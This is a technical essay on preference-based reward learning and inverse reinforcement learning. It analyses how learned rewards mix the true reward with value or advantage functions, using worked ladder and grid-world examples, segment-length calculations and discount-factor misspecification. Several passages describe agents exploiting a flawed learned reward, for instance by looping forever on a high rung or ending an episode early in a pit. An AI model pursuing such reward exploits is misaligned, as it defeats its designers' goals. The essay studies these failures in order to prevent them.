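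Adding the missing constant to V would not remove the agent's incentive to stay on the top rung. Suppose the agent returns to the ground after each jump, so the task never ends, and the learned reward is the person's estimate V(k) = 10k. An agent that keeps fetching the key visits each of the eleven rungs once per cycle and averages a reward of 50 per step, while an agent that stays on the top rung averages 100. Adding a constant raises both averages equally.

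Comparisons between steps that start in different states can determine c(s). With enough such comparisons, the learner recovers Q* plus a single constant if people judge by bootstrapped return, and A* plus a single constant if they judge by regret.

In the delivery experiment, people were somewhere in between. If we apply the weights that best fitted their choices to single steps on the ladder, staying on the top rung scores 0.94 × 90 − 0.53 × 100, or about 32 per step. Jumping scores 100 − 53 = 47, but only once, so the agent would stay. This calculation is rough because the weights come from a different task. With full weight on the last state, jumping would be better only if the weight on the first state were at least about 0.89 in size.

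### When people choose by regret

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2024) studies what a learner recovers if it assumes people choose by partial return when they choose by regret. Both models score a segment by summing one number per step, and the fitting procedure is the same whether that number is a reward or an advantage. A learner meant to estimate reward therefore estimates A* instead. Unlike the result about V, this holds for segments of any length. Bootstrapped return adds a value only once, at the end of the segment, which makes longer segments harder to analyse.

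The exact A* is a safe reward to maximise. Knox and colleagues show this with a more general theorem: if the highest reward available in every state is 0, the best policies are those that always take an action with a reward of 0. No reward is positive, so no policy can have a total above 0. Every state has an action with a reward of 0, so a total of 0 is possible from anywhere. Every state therefore has an optimal value of 0, and each action's value is its immediate reward.

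The advantage meets this condition by definition, so the best policies for A* are those that always take an action that is best for the true reward. This holds for any discount factor engineers later use to train the agent, whereas changing the discount factor can change which policy is best for the true reward.

Equivalently, A* is the true reward after potential-based shaping with V* as the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell singled out V* as an especially useful potential because it leaves the agent little to learn. The immediate reward then ranks the actions, so the agent can take the one with the highest advantage without planning ahead. A* also preserves most of the information about the goal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that A* determines the true reward up to shaping and changes that leave each action's expected reward the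 same.

As with other shaping, the guarantee can fail without discounting. On the undiscounted ladder, every move between rungs has an advantage of 0, so even the exact A* gives the agent no reason to fetch the key. Discounting solves this, but the margin for error can be small. Staying on the top rung has an advantage of −10 per step with γ = 0.9, −1 with γ = 0.99 and only −0.1 with γ = 0.999. If the learner's estimate is too high by enough to make this advantage positive, staying forever has a positive total.

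### Experiments with an approximate advantage function

A learner with limited data can only approximate A*. Knox and colleagues tested the effect of the approximation errors in small grid worlds similar to the delivery game. A program made the choices instead of people. It calculated each segment's regret and either always chose the segment with less regret or added logistic noise to the choice.

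The researchers then compared two ways to use the learned function. A *greedy* agent took the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. A *planning* agent treated the learned advantage as a reward and maximised its total, as the standard method does. They scaled the scores so that the best policy gets 1 and random moves get 0, and counted anything above 0.9 as near optimal. An agent that never finishes can score −1,000 or less, so they raised all scores below −1 to −1 before averaging.

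The main test in the 2023 preprint of *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* used 30 random grids, each 5 to 10 cells high and 3 to 15 cells wide. Each step subtracted 1 from the total reward, and one cell ended the episode in success and added between 0 and 50. Some grids also had cells that ended the episode in failure and subtracted 5 to 50, as well as smaller bonuses and penalties. Each segment was three random actions from a random starting cell. In one version of the data, the researchers discarded any segment where the episode ended before the third step.

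With this version, the planning agent performed poorly and the greedy agent did much better. The cause was the constant, c, that one can add to every step's reward without changing the predicted choices. Adding c doesn't affect the greedy agent, because the same action still scores highest, but it changes how much the planning agent gains by continuing.

In the treasure hunter's row of cells, both positive and negative constants can make the robot behave badly. Without discounting, a step towards the treasure has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. If c = 2, a step away followed by a step back gives a total reward of 0 + 2 = 2, so the robot can get more reward by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the treasure. If a pit to the left of cell 0 ends the episode with a reward of −10, falling into it from cell 0 has an advantage of −10 − 13 = −23. With c = −10, the six steps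 from cell 1 to the treasure give −60 in total, while the two steps into the pit give −12 − 33 = −45, so the robot would go into the pit to end the episode sooner.

Knox and colleagues fix this by letting segments continue after the episode has ended. The agent stays in an end state, where each further step has a reward of 0. A segment that reaches the goal on its first step and then spends two steps in the end state has a regret of 0, and so does a segment of three optimal steps elsewhere. A person who chooses by regret is therefore equally likely to choose either. But if the learned function adds a constant c to each step outside the end state, the segments score c and 3c, which are equal only if c = 0.

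When the researchers included such segments, the planning agent improved significantly at every amount of data except the smallest, 300 comparisons. The greedy agent's results did not change noticeably. (The results figure's caption swaps the two agents, but according to both the main text and the preprint's appendix, the planning agent benefits.) The highest learned advantage in each state also moved closer to 0 but did not reach it. Knox and colleagues suspect that this problem partly explains why researchers often give every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did.

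One could also subtract the highest value in each state from the values of all the actions there, so that the highest is always 0. In 90 smaller grids, this removed any difference between the two agents, as the theorem predicts. Knox and colleagues advise against it in practice because it can do harm if people choose by partial return. If people chose that way on the ladder, the learner would have found the true reward, in which only the jump earns a reward. After the subtraction, the jump has a reward of 0, as does any move on the lower rungs, so an agent could ignore the key without losing any reward.

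The researchers also looked at when the two agents behave differently, using 1,080 runs on 90 very small grids, each at most five cells high and two wide. In a third of the grids, the best policy was never to finish. The researchers varied the number of comparisons (from 10 to 1,000), the segment length (one or two steps), and whether the choices were noisy. The agents' scores differed in only 75 runs.

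In 73 of the 75 runs, Knox and colleagues could predict which agent would do better from the sign of the best loop's total learned advantage. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal. If some loop has a positive total, the planning agent can go around it forever and has no reason to finish. If every loop has a negative total, it will finish as soon as finishing gives a higher total than continuing, even when continuing is the right thing to do. The researchers do not know what determines the sign of the best loop's total, so an engineer cannot rely on it being the right one.

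Mistaking the advantage function for reward can even be useful. In 100 grids, the researchers trained agents by trial and error on an advantage function learned from 100,000 noiseless comparisons. These agents learned faster than agents trained on the true reward because the learned function gave immediate feedback on whether a step was good. The greedy agent did better still because it needed no trial-and-error training.

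Knox and colleagues suggest that these results may explain why the partial return model works so well in practice even though it describes people poorly. They still recommend acting on the learned advantages directly, because planning with them as a reward wastes computation and often gives the agent an arbitrary tendency to finish too early or too late, even with the extra steps after the end. The experiments assume that the regret model is exactly right and calculate advantages from the real environment. If people give the starting state too little weight, the learned reward also contains some of V*. The extra steps would not remove it, because they can correct a constant shift but V* differs from state to state.

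## What is learned as segments grow longer

Most clips last longer than one step, and the people who watch them probably do not all choose by regret. For longer trajectories, Marklund and colleagues predict "some confluence of the reward and value function", followed by severe misalignment, but they do not prove this or say how quickly the mixture changes with length.

If the weight on value falls quickly as segments grow longer, engineers could mostly solve the problem by showing people longer clips, but if it falls slowly, the clips would have to be longer than people are willing to watch.

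### One last value, many states

Suppose again that the reward depends on the state alone, that the person chooses by bootstrapped return without discounting, and that the learner counts every state in a segment, including the last. Write W(s) = V(s) − r(s) for the reward that the person expects after state s. The person's score for a segment is then

r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(last state) + W(last state)

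The learner's score is the sum of r̂ over the same states. With r̂ = r, it matches everything except W(last state). That remainder depends only on where the segment ends, but the learner has no separate term for the end. It can only approximate the remainder by adding something to the reward of every state. If it adds a fraction a of W, the learned reward is

r̂(s) = r(s) + aW(s) = (1 − a)r(s) + aV(s)

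So a is the weight on value, which Marklund and colleagues call the degree of conflation and write as β. When two single steps start in the same state, they differ only in their last state. The learner can then add all of W, so a = 1 and the learned reward is V, as in their theorem. In a longer segment, the last state is one of many, so adding all of W to each state would overshoot.

### Coin flips on the ladder

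On the ladder, one can calculate a. The calculation is a simple illustration and does not appear in Marklund and colleagues' paper.

Let two segments of T steps start on the same rung, and let a fair coin decide at each step whether the agent goes up or down. Every rung has a reward of 0, and the person's estimate of value is V(k) = 10k, so the person's score is 10 times the final rung. The learner's score is 10a times the sum of the rungs visited. The shared first rung cancels, so heights can be measured from there. Write hₜ for the height after t steps. The learner then needs the a that brings a(h₁ + h₂ + … + h at step T) as close as possible to the final height. By least squares, this is

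a = covariance of the final height with the sum of heights / variance of the sum of heights

Each coin flip has a variance of 1. The final height and the height after t steps have the first t flips in common, so their covariance is t. Adding this up over all steps gives the numerator:

1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2

For the denominator, the first flip affects all T heights, the second affects T − 1 of them, and the last affects only one. The variance of the sum is therefore

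T² + (T − 1)² + … + 1² = T(T + 1)(2T + 1)/6

Dividing the first by the second leaves

a = 3/(2T + 1)

Comparing two segments doubles both the covariance and the variance, so a stays the same.

We can see what an agent does with this reward by treating holding the key as a final state with a reward of M = 100. Nothing follows that state, so its value is also 100, and so is its learned reward for any a. An agent on the top rung can get 100 at the next step, or stay and get 100a at every step from then on. Staying forever totals 100a/(1 − γ), so the agent never fetches the key if a > 1 − γ. The table uses γ = 0.99.

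| Segment length T | Weight on value, a | Learned reward per step on the top rung | Total for staying forever | Total for fetching the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 27 | 2,727 | 100 |
| 25 | 0.059 | 5.9 | 588 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 1.5 | 149 | 100 |
| 150 | 0.00997 | 0.997 | 99.7 | 100 |

The agent stays on the rung for every segment length up to 149 steps. With 100-step segments, the learned reward is almost entirely the true reward, with very little value mixed in, but the agent still behaves as badly as it does with single-step segments. It looks about 100 steps ahead, so the small error in the learned reward is counted about 100 times.

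With other discount factors, the agent stays for lengths up to 14 steps at γ = 0.9 and up to 1,499 at γ = 0.999. In each case, people would have to watch segments about one and a half times as long as the agent looks ahead before this changed. Marklund and colleagues' claim about severe misalignment therefore holds on this ladder for a wide range of lengths, but not all.

Christiano and colleagues used much shorter clips than that. Their Atari clips had 25 steps, with γ = 0.99. Their clips of simulated robots had 15 to 60 steps, depending on the task, with γ = 0.995, which corresponds to looking about 200 steps ahead. On the ladder, these discount factors would require clips of 150 and 300 steps. Their learned rewards may still have been better than the ladder's, since most tasks do not let an agent sit still next to a large reward.

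### How far to trust the formula

The formula depends on several simplifications, and some of them make the problem look worse than it is.

The ladder has eleven rungs, unlike the walk, which is unbounded. If the agent instead starts on the middle rung and stays put when a flip would take it off the ladder, the weight on value falls faster, to roughly 0.04 at 25 steps and 0.007 at 100. With γ = 0.99, the agent would fetch the key once segments reached a little under 80 steps.

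Real agents, however, do not move by coin flips. If each segment goes up or down at its own steady speed, the final height predicts the earlier heights better, and the weight is 2/(T + 1). The agent would then stay on the rung for segments of up to 198 steps.

The example also uses least squares instead of the logistic fit. The two nearly agree when the compared scores are close together, but a difference of 10 per rung is large. The learner in this example can choose only one number, a, while a real learner can choose a separate reward for each rung and might approximate the final value with a function that is not a multiple of V. Marklund and colleagues have a similar reservation about their own definition, because they doubt that learned rewards in real settings are exact mixtures of r and V, though they expect anticipated reward to influence those learned rewards heavily.

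### Why the weight falls roughly as 1/T

The same decline occurs in other environments. The reason is easiest to see when segments are much longer than the *mixing time*, the number of steps after which the agent's position no longer depends much on where it started.

Let c₀ be the variance of W at a typical step, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be the covariances between W at steps that are one, two or more steps apart. Beyond the mixing time, these covariances are close to zero, so their sum

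C = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …

is finite. The last state is related only to the states shortly before it. The covariance between W(last state) and the sum of W over the whole segment is therefore about C, however long the segment is. But the variance of that sum keeps growing, because each additional state brings its own variation. A state in the middle is related to its neighbours on both sides, so it adds about c₀ + 2(c₁ + c₂ + …), which is 2C − c₀. Over T steps this gives

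a ≈ C / (T(2C − c₀))

If successive states are independent, C = c₀ and a = 1/T. If W changes slowly, C is much larger than c₀ and a approaches 1/(2T). The two unbounded examples on the ladder never mix, but their weights also fall as 1/T for large T, with constants of 1.5 and 2.

The same holds if the learner adds something other than a multiple of V to each state's reward. The additions are summed over T steps, but they have to fit a remainder that occurs only once per segment. The variance of the number of visits to each state grows in proportion to T, while the covariance between that number and the last value stays bounded, so the addition to each state's reward shrinks roughly as 1/T.

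The weight on the value at the end of a segment falls faster with length if people discount the end of a long segment. In the choice model of *SP3O*, the person gives full weight to the first reward and multiplies the value at the end by γ^(T − 1), where T is the number of steps in the segment. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 0.37 for a segment of 100 steps and less than 0.01 for one of 500. People who watch a ten-second clip may not discount its last second in this way.

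### When extra length changes nothing

A learner that assigns rewards to actions does not have to spread the last value over all the states. Suppose that each action has only one possible outcome and that the two segments start in the same state. The values of the states in the middle cancel, as they did for regret, and the shared V(first state) drops out of the comparison. The learner can then reproduce every choice exactly with

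r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

In the ladder example, this is the shaped reward, which gives 10 for climbing and −10 for descending. It fits two-step and 200-step segments equally well, while the true reward fits neither. Lengthening the segments therefore does not lead the learner to switch to the true reward.

If the person's V is V*, the learned function is the advantage A*, so the learner makes the same harmless mistake as when people choose by regret. For any other V, the learned function is the true reward plus a shaping term with V as its potential. The person and the learner should both use the discount factor that the agent will use, because otherwise the guarantee that shaping preserves optimal policies can fail.

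Length does matter when segments grow from one step to two. Comparisons of single steps from a shared start leave a constant c(s) undetermined in every state. With two steps, the score also includes the middle state's constant. From rung 5, the agent can pass through rung 4, 5 or 6, so the score fits the comparisons only if these three rungs have the same constant. Comparisons from rung 6 require the same of rungs 5, 6 and 7, and so on, until the whole ladder has a single constant. (Without the option to stay, the even rungs could still have a different constant from the odd ones.) Adding more steps after the second determines nothing further.

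This exception requires that both segments start in the same state and that each action's outcome is certain. If the segments start in different states, V(first state) no longer cancels, and the learner has to spread it over T steps, so it learns A* plus a share of V that again falls roughly as 1/T. Different starting states are more realistic. Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset the agent to a chosen state, so the two segments in a pair generally began in different ones. People who choose by regret avoid the problem, because they subtract the value of the first state themselves.

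Suppose next that the rungs are slippery, so that chance decides whether the agent goes up or down. The learner then has no climbing action to credit, so it rewards high rungs instead. The same least-squares calculation gives a weight of 3/(2T − 1) for segments of two or more steps, almost the same as before.

The effect of longer segments depends partly on the inputs of the reward function. Christiano and colleagues' network for simulated robots took an observation and an action, while their Atari network took the four most recent frames, which show which way things are moving. In principle, a network like the Atari one can reward an agent for climbing without rewarding it for being high up, though nothing guarantees that it will.

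### Complete episodes

When a segment runs to the end of the task, W(last state) is 0, so the learner has no leftover value to spread. People who choose by bootstrapped return then choose exactly as the standard method assumes. This change happens abruptly when the segment reaches the end, however long the segment is. A 1,000-step segment that stops one rung short of the key still has leftover value, while an eleven-step episode that ends with the key has none.

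A learner could give extra reward for standing on high rungs only if its predictions stayed accurate. Suppose two episodes both end with the key, but one spends 50 more steps on the top rung. People who do not care about the delay will choose each about half the time. If the learned reward were 5.9 per step on that rung, the slower episode would get 295 more reward, and the learner would predict that people nearly always choose it. Training on complete episodes rules out this kind of mistake if the data include agents that linger. It does not rule out shaping, but shaping is harmless as long as the agent acts in the same environment.

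A segment is complete only if nothing the person cares about happens after it ends, and many tasks never reach such a point. No clip in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues was complete in this sense. They removed all variable-length episodes because when an episode ends can reveal what the task is about. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and the end of the game from the agent, which turned each game into one continuous episode. They had good reasons for these changes, but the changes also removed the only kind of comparison in which value cannot be mistaken for reward.

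### What it costs to learn from long segments

Recent theory gives an idea of how much harder it is to learn from long segments. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes a common set-up that divides an episode of H steps into m equal segments and gives the agent feedback only at the end of each segment. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward at every step when m = H, and the agent gets one piece of feedback for the whole trajectory when m = 1.

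In this set-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) compares two kinds of feedback. One is the sum of the rewards in a segment, with some noise. The other is a yes or no, where the chance of a yes is the logistic function of that sum. For yes-or-no answers, the bounds on how much reward the agent loses while it learns depend on

exp(H × r_max / (2m))

where r_max is the largest possible reward for one step. Since H/m is the segment length, the cost grows exponentially with length. For an episode of 100 steps with rewards of up to 0.1, the factor is about 148 with one segment and about 1.6 with ten. The logistic function explains why. Once the sum is large, the answer is nearly always yes, and one more yes carries almost no information. If the agent receives the sum itself, the number of segments makes hardly any difference.

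These results concern ratings of single segments, but comparisons use the same logistic function. When two long segments differ greatly in score, people's choice between them is predictable and reveals little about the size of the difference. Longer segments therefore reduce the weight on value and make each answer less informative per step watched.

*SP3O* derives a trade-off of this kind. Its algorithm does not fit a reward function, so the value at the end of a segment does not contaminate anything; the algorithm needs it to judge actions whose effects come later. The difficulty is that people may estimate it wrongly. Let ν be the largest error in a person's estimate, N the number of steps that people watch for each update of the agent, and δ the chance that the bound fails. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated performance of a policy is then at most

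(1/(1 − γ)) × √(T log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(T − 1) × ν

The first term grows with T because the same viewing time yields fewer segments. The second shrinks because a person's error about the future counts for less when the future is further off. The segment length that minimizes the bound increases with viewing time. With γ = 0.99, ν = 10 and δ = 0.05, it is about 135 steps if people watch 100,000 steps and about 290 if they watch a million.

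The *SP3O* experiments showed the same pattern with simulated choices on HalfCheetah, a standard task in which a two-legged robot learns to run. They covered segments of 5 to 40 steps and six viewing budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, with results averaged over 4,000 runs. The best segment length rose steadily with the budget. A wider comparison on three robot tasks tested *SP3O* against three algorithms that compare whole trajectories. Two of the three were matched to *SP3O* on the number of steps shown to the simulated judge, while the third used fewer comparisons. At the longest horizon, *SP3O* outperformed all three in every task with at least one of the three segment lengths tested. The algorithms also differ in other ways, so segment length may not account for the entire gap.

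*LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning several objectives from the preferences of different teachers, also worked with shorter segments, but longer ones improved its results. *LEMUR* suggests that longer segments may give the learner more context. On a simulated cheetah task, segment length had a larger effect than a more sophisticated way of choosing which segments to compare.

An older test shows that longer segments can help for reasons unrelated to value. Knox and colleagues simulated choices in 30 small grid worlds, with segments of 1 to 20 steps and between 3 and 3,000 comparisons. They used the same choice model to generate each set of choices and to learn from it. With longer segments, the partial return learner improved markedly on noiseless choices and somewhat less on noisy ones. The regret learner gained little or nothing. At 20 steps, the two performed about equally well on noiseless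 choices.

In this test, the simulated people who chose by partial return ignored the future, so the benefit of longer segments can't have come from diluting value. Without noise, comparing single steps shows only which reward is larger, but comparing longer segments can set several small rewards against one large one, which gives some information about their sizes. Knox and colleagues also point out that long segments cover more combinations of events but make it harder to tell which step deserves the credit.

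These experiments measured how well the trained agents performed, not how much value the learned reward contained, and performance depends on many other things. The 1/T decline is therefore still a prediction from a model of choice. To test it directly, researchers would need to vary the segment length, hold everything else fixed and compare the learned reward with a known r and V.

### Credit within the clip

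In 2017, Christiano and colleagues noticed signs of value in their learned rewards. On the simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. They suggested that the learned reward was "slightly better shaped", because the procedure gives positive reward to any behaviour that is typically followed by high reward. Marklund and colleagues cite this work as evidence that standard methods can produce reward functions that express value.

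The evidence is less direct than it looks because the 1,400 comparisons came from a program that always chose the clip with more true reward, without accounting for what would happen after the clip. If the suggested explanation is right, value must have entered the learned reward in some other way.

The learner may not have had enough data to assign credit within the clip. For example, people prefer a clip in which an agent climbs from rung 7 to rung 10 and jumps to the key over one in which it stays on the ground. The learner can explain this preference with a reward of 100 for the jump or 25 for each of the four steps. Training often penalises large rewards, which favours the even split. If the penalty is the square of each reward, it totals 2,500 for four rewards of 25 and 10,000 for a single reward of 100. The climbing then receives reward because it tends to come before the jump. Enough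 clips in which the agent reaches the upper rungs without jumping would correct this.

Longer clips make this problem worse because more steps share the credit for each good event. So with a limited number of comparisons, lengthening the clips may remove value that comes from people's expectations and add value that comes from poor credit assignment. The calculations for the ladder assume unlimited data and leave out the second effect.

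The racing game Enduro gives better evidence about people. An agent trained on contractors' choices did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the true reward, which the second agent had difficulty finding by chance. Christiano and colleagues explain that the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars. Yet they had instructed the contractors in writing to judge only what they saw happen in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, which in effect asked for choices by partial return. If their explanation is correct, such an instruction is not enough to stop people from crediting progress.

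### How long people can usefully watch

Christiano and colleagues also compared clips with single frames, but only on the robot tasks. Single frames gave much worse results for the same number of comparisons. The researchers found that, in general, longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip and significantly less helpful per frame.

Human raters use their time most efficiently on clips of moderate length. With very short clips, they spent most of their time working out what was going on. With longer ones, the time they needed rose roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose about the shortest length at which this proportional rise had begun, 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari. In the Atari game Qbert, their agent still failed to get past the first level with human feedback, and they suspected that raters found the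 short clips confusing.

The ladder's requirements translate into viewing time. At the Atari speed of 15 steps per second, 150 steps take 10 seconds, six times as long as Christiano and colleagues' clips. For the robots, 300 steps would take between 7.5 and 30 seconds. People could watch clips of this length, but the same money would buy perhaps a sixth as many Atari comparisons. With γ = 0.999, the clips would have to last 100 seconds, and for agents that plan over hours the approach becomes unworkable. *SP3O* gives the example of self-driving cars, where a person could hardly compare two hours-long drives.

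Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short segments, whereas earlier researchers had asked them to compare whole trajectories. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier researchers but needed less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison of whole trajectories took more than ten times as long. For a short task, such as a single attempt at picking up a cup, the extra time may be worthwhile because no value remains after a complete episode ends.

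The argument for longer clips also depends on people judging long clips as they judge short ones, by adding up everything in the clip and giving the future the same weight. But someone who has watched for 30 seconds may remember the last few seconds best and choose mainly by how things stood at the end. The weight on value would then fall more slowly than 1/T, or hardly at all. The weights from the delivery experiment don't show whether this happens, because most of its segments had only three steps, and people could weight the end of a 150-step clip quite differently.

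## Learning from demonstrations and the horizon the learner assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning takes account of what follows each action, which the usual model of comparisons does not. This requires a discount factor, which describes how much the demonstrator cares about later rewards, and most methods take it as known. A learner that assumes too low a discount factor has to explain the demonstrator's farsighted actions by assigning them extra immediate reward.

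### What a learner with the wrong discount recovers

Write γ for the demonstrator's discount factor and γ̂ for the one the learner assumes. The demonstrator is the noisy expert from before, with rewards measured in units that make λ equal to 1:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′)

V(s) = log of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all actions

This V is slightly higher than V* because it includes a bonus for keeping the policy random. On the ladder with M = 100 and γ = 0.9, the difference is less than 0.1 on every rung, so the earlier values still apply.

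Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), describe every reward function that produces a given policy of this kind. One can pick any function v of the state, and exactly one reward function then has v as its value function and π as its best policy. For a learner that plans with γ̂, that reward function is

r̂(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ̂ × expected v(s′)

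Cao and colleagues state the theorem for a learner that knows the discount factor. The result for a wrong one is a short derivation from it. The demonstrator's log π is Q − V, or r + γ × expected V(s′) − V(s). If we choose v = V, the V(s) terms cancel, which leaves

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + (γ − γ̂) × expected V(s′)

Any other choice of v adds potential-based shaping with potential V − v and discount factor γ̂, so every reward that fits the demonstrations is this one plus such shaping.

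If γ̂ = γ, the value term disappears and the learner recovers r up to shaping. If γ̂ = 0, the formula gives r + γ × expected V(s′), which is the action value Q. Shaping then only adds a free constant in each state, as with comparisons of single steps. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted in this way. If γ̂ is above γ, value gets a negative weight, so the learned reward penalizes steps that lead to high-value states. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) uses an equivalent construction for noiseless experts to prove that a policy that is optimal for a short horizon is also optimal for a longer one under some other reward.

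Suppose engineers use this r̂ to train an agent on the ladder with a discount factor of 0.9, so that it looks as far ahead as the demonstrator did.

| Assumed γ̂ | Steps the learner thinks the demonstrator looks ahead | Learned reward per step for staying on the top rung | Total for staying forever | Total for jumping at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90 | 900 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40 | 400 | 100 |
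| 0.7 | 3.3 | 20 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The agent stays on the rung if γ̂ is below 0.8. For other discount factors too, the agent never fetches the key if the learner assumed less than half of the demonstrator's real horizon.

The agent fetches the key if it also plans with γ̂, because r̂ has to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour when combined with γ̂. With γ̂ = 0.5, for example, staying forever totals 40/(1 − 0.5) = 80, which is less than 100. An engineer who tests the agent with the discount factor used for learning would therefore see nothing wrong.

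A wrong γ̂ is not always harmful. With v = 0, the theorem gives r̂ = log π, which is the advantage. This reward fits the demonstrations for any γ̂ and still sends the agent to the key. Other rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, so which one a method returns depends on how the method is built.

### Why more demonstrations do not settle it

With enough demonstrations, the learner can find π exactly by measuring how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, but demonstrations in one environment can reveal nothing more. Cao and colleagues point out that n states with k actions each have n × k unknown rewards, while the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves n unknowns, one per state, which correspond to the values v(s). On the ladder, with eleven rungs and three actions on each, the learner has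 22 numbers from which to work out 33 rewards.

Longer demonstrations don't help either, since they only add observations of the same policy π. An expert who never errs reveals even less, because a reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal and so is consistent with anything the expert does.

The difference between the advantage and the true reward matters when the environment changes. Suppose an agent climbs a ladder using "up" and "down" buttons, then moves to a second ladder where the buttons are reversed. If r̂ is the advantage from the first ladder, then on the lower rungs pressing "up" gives 0 and every other button gives less than 0. An agent that starts on the ground of the second ladder will keep pressing "up" and never leave the ground. With the true reward, it would learn to press "down" and fetch the key.

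Economists have the same problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which they use to infer people's preferences from a series of decisions. The models assume that people always choose what is best for them at the time, but that this depends partly on a random "shock" to each option, which the person can see and the researcher can't. The choices therefore look noisy to the researcher. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, show that one standard distribution of shocks leads to the exponential choice rule above. They also prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, John Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, an economic method from the 1980s, is equivalent to maximum causal entropy IRL, a popular machine-learning method.

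Economists also have a practical reason to want the reward itself. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when a government changes its policy. A model that only reproduces past behaviour will make wrong predictions after such a change.

### Different discounts, different environments and deadlines

A learner can get the missing numbers by observing a second demonstrator who has the same reward but a different discount factor. On rung 9, a demonstrator with γ = 0.9 prefers climbing to staying by 90 − 81 = 9, while one with γ = 0.5 prefers it by 50 − 25 = 25. The reward they share cannot be the first demonstrator's advantage function, because then both would prefer climbing by 9.

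Cao and colleagues prove that two such demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant, provided the learner knows both discount factors and the environment is varied enough. The result also holds if the demonstrators share a discount factor but act in sufficiently different environments. For example, someone using the ladder with its buttons swapped would press "down" to climb, which rules out a reward for pressing "up".

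The proof compares two ways of writing the same reward, one with each demonstrator's value function. This gives one equation for every state and action, but only two unknown values for every state. If the actions lead to enough different states, the equations have a single solution apart from the constant. In practice, though, two demonstrators with discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91 behave almost identically, so small errors in estimating their policies could cause large errors in the reward.

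A deadline can serve the same purpose with only one demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator has T steps in total and the reward doesn't depend on the time. At the last step there is no future, so the choice depends only on r. At every earlier step it also depends on the value of what can still happen. On rung 9 with one step left, the demonstrator is equally likely to climb, stay or descend. With two steps left, it will almost certainly climb, because that leaves one step to jump. A learner that sees both cases can infer that climbing is useful only because it makes the jump possible.

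The last step only shows how the actions within a state compare. Comparing different states requires the earlier steps, so T must be long enough for the demonstrator to reach every state. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) worked out when this is possible in deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues generalised their result. If the demonstrator can stay in the starting state and can reach any other state within d steps, a horizon of d + 1 steps is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. On the ladder, the demonstrator can hold the key after eleven steps, so a horizon of twelve is enough.

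If the demonstrator cannot stay put, two round trips from the starting state are enough if their lengths have no common factor, though the horizon may need to be longer. On a ladder that the demonstrator can never leave, where every step must go up or down, all round trips have even lengths. The learner could then add a bonus to every even rung without changing its predictions, as in single-step comparisons without the option to stay.

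These results require a real deadline that the demonstrator plans for. The end of a 30-second recording doesn't count, because the person was still acting with the rest of the day in mind. The learner also needs the discount factor, any reward given at the end, and many demonstrations that run up to the deadline.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another approach is to restrict what the reward can be. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) did this in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In adversarial IRL, an agent tries to imitate the demonstrator while a second program, the discriminator, tries to tell them apart. The discriminator sees a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the demonstrator:

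D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π_agent(a | s))

Training adjusts f, and the agent learns from f in turn. If the agent and the demonstrator visit a state equally often, the best possible estimate is the demonstrator's probability for the action divided by the sum of both probabilities. So exp f must equal the demonstrator's π(a | s), which gives

f(s, a) = log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The discriminator therefore learns the advantage function. The formula already includes the agent's own probability, so f does not have to change once the agent imitates perfectly and D is ½ everywhere.

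To get from the advantage to the reward, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f = g(s) + γ̂h(s′) − h(s)

If the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). With the right discount factor, g = r and h = V is one solution. Any other solution must change h by the same amount at all states reachable from s in one step, because g(s) and h(s) don't depend on the action. On the ladder, these groups of states overlap and link all the rungs, as in comparisons of two-step segments, so h and g can each change only by a constant. The learner can then keep g as the reward and discard h.

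Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues had not stated precisely what their result requires of the actions. Suppose there is only one action, and it can lead at random to any state. All the states are linked, but the demonstrator never makes a choice, so there is nothing to learn from. Cao and colleagues show that linked states are necessary and sufficient for the result if the actions' outcomes are not random, or if every state has enough actions with different effects.

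Restricting the reward to depend only on the state is an assumption about what people want. If climbing is tiring, the reward depends on the action, and no state-only reward can be correct. Learners can detect some of these errors, because many policies are not optimal for any state-only reward.

However, they cannot detect a wrong discount factor in this way. If γ̂ differs from γ, the split still fits perfectly, with h = (γ/γ̂)V and

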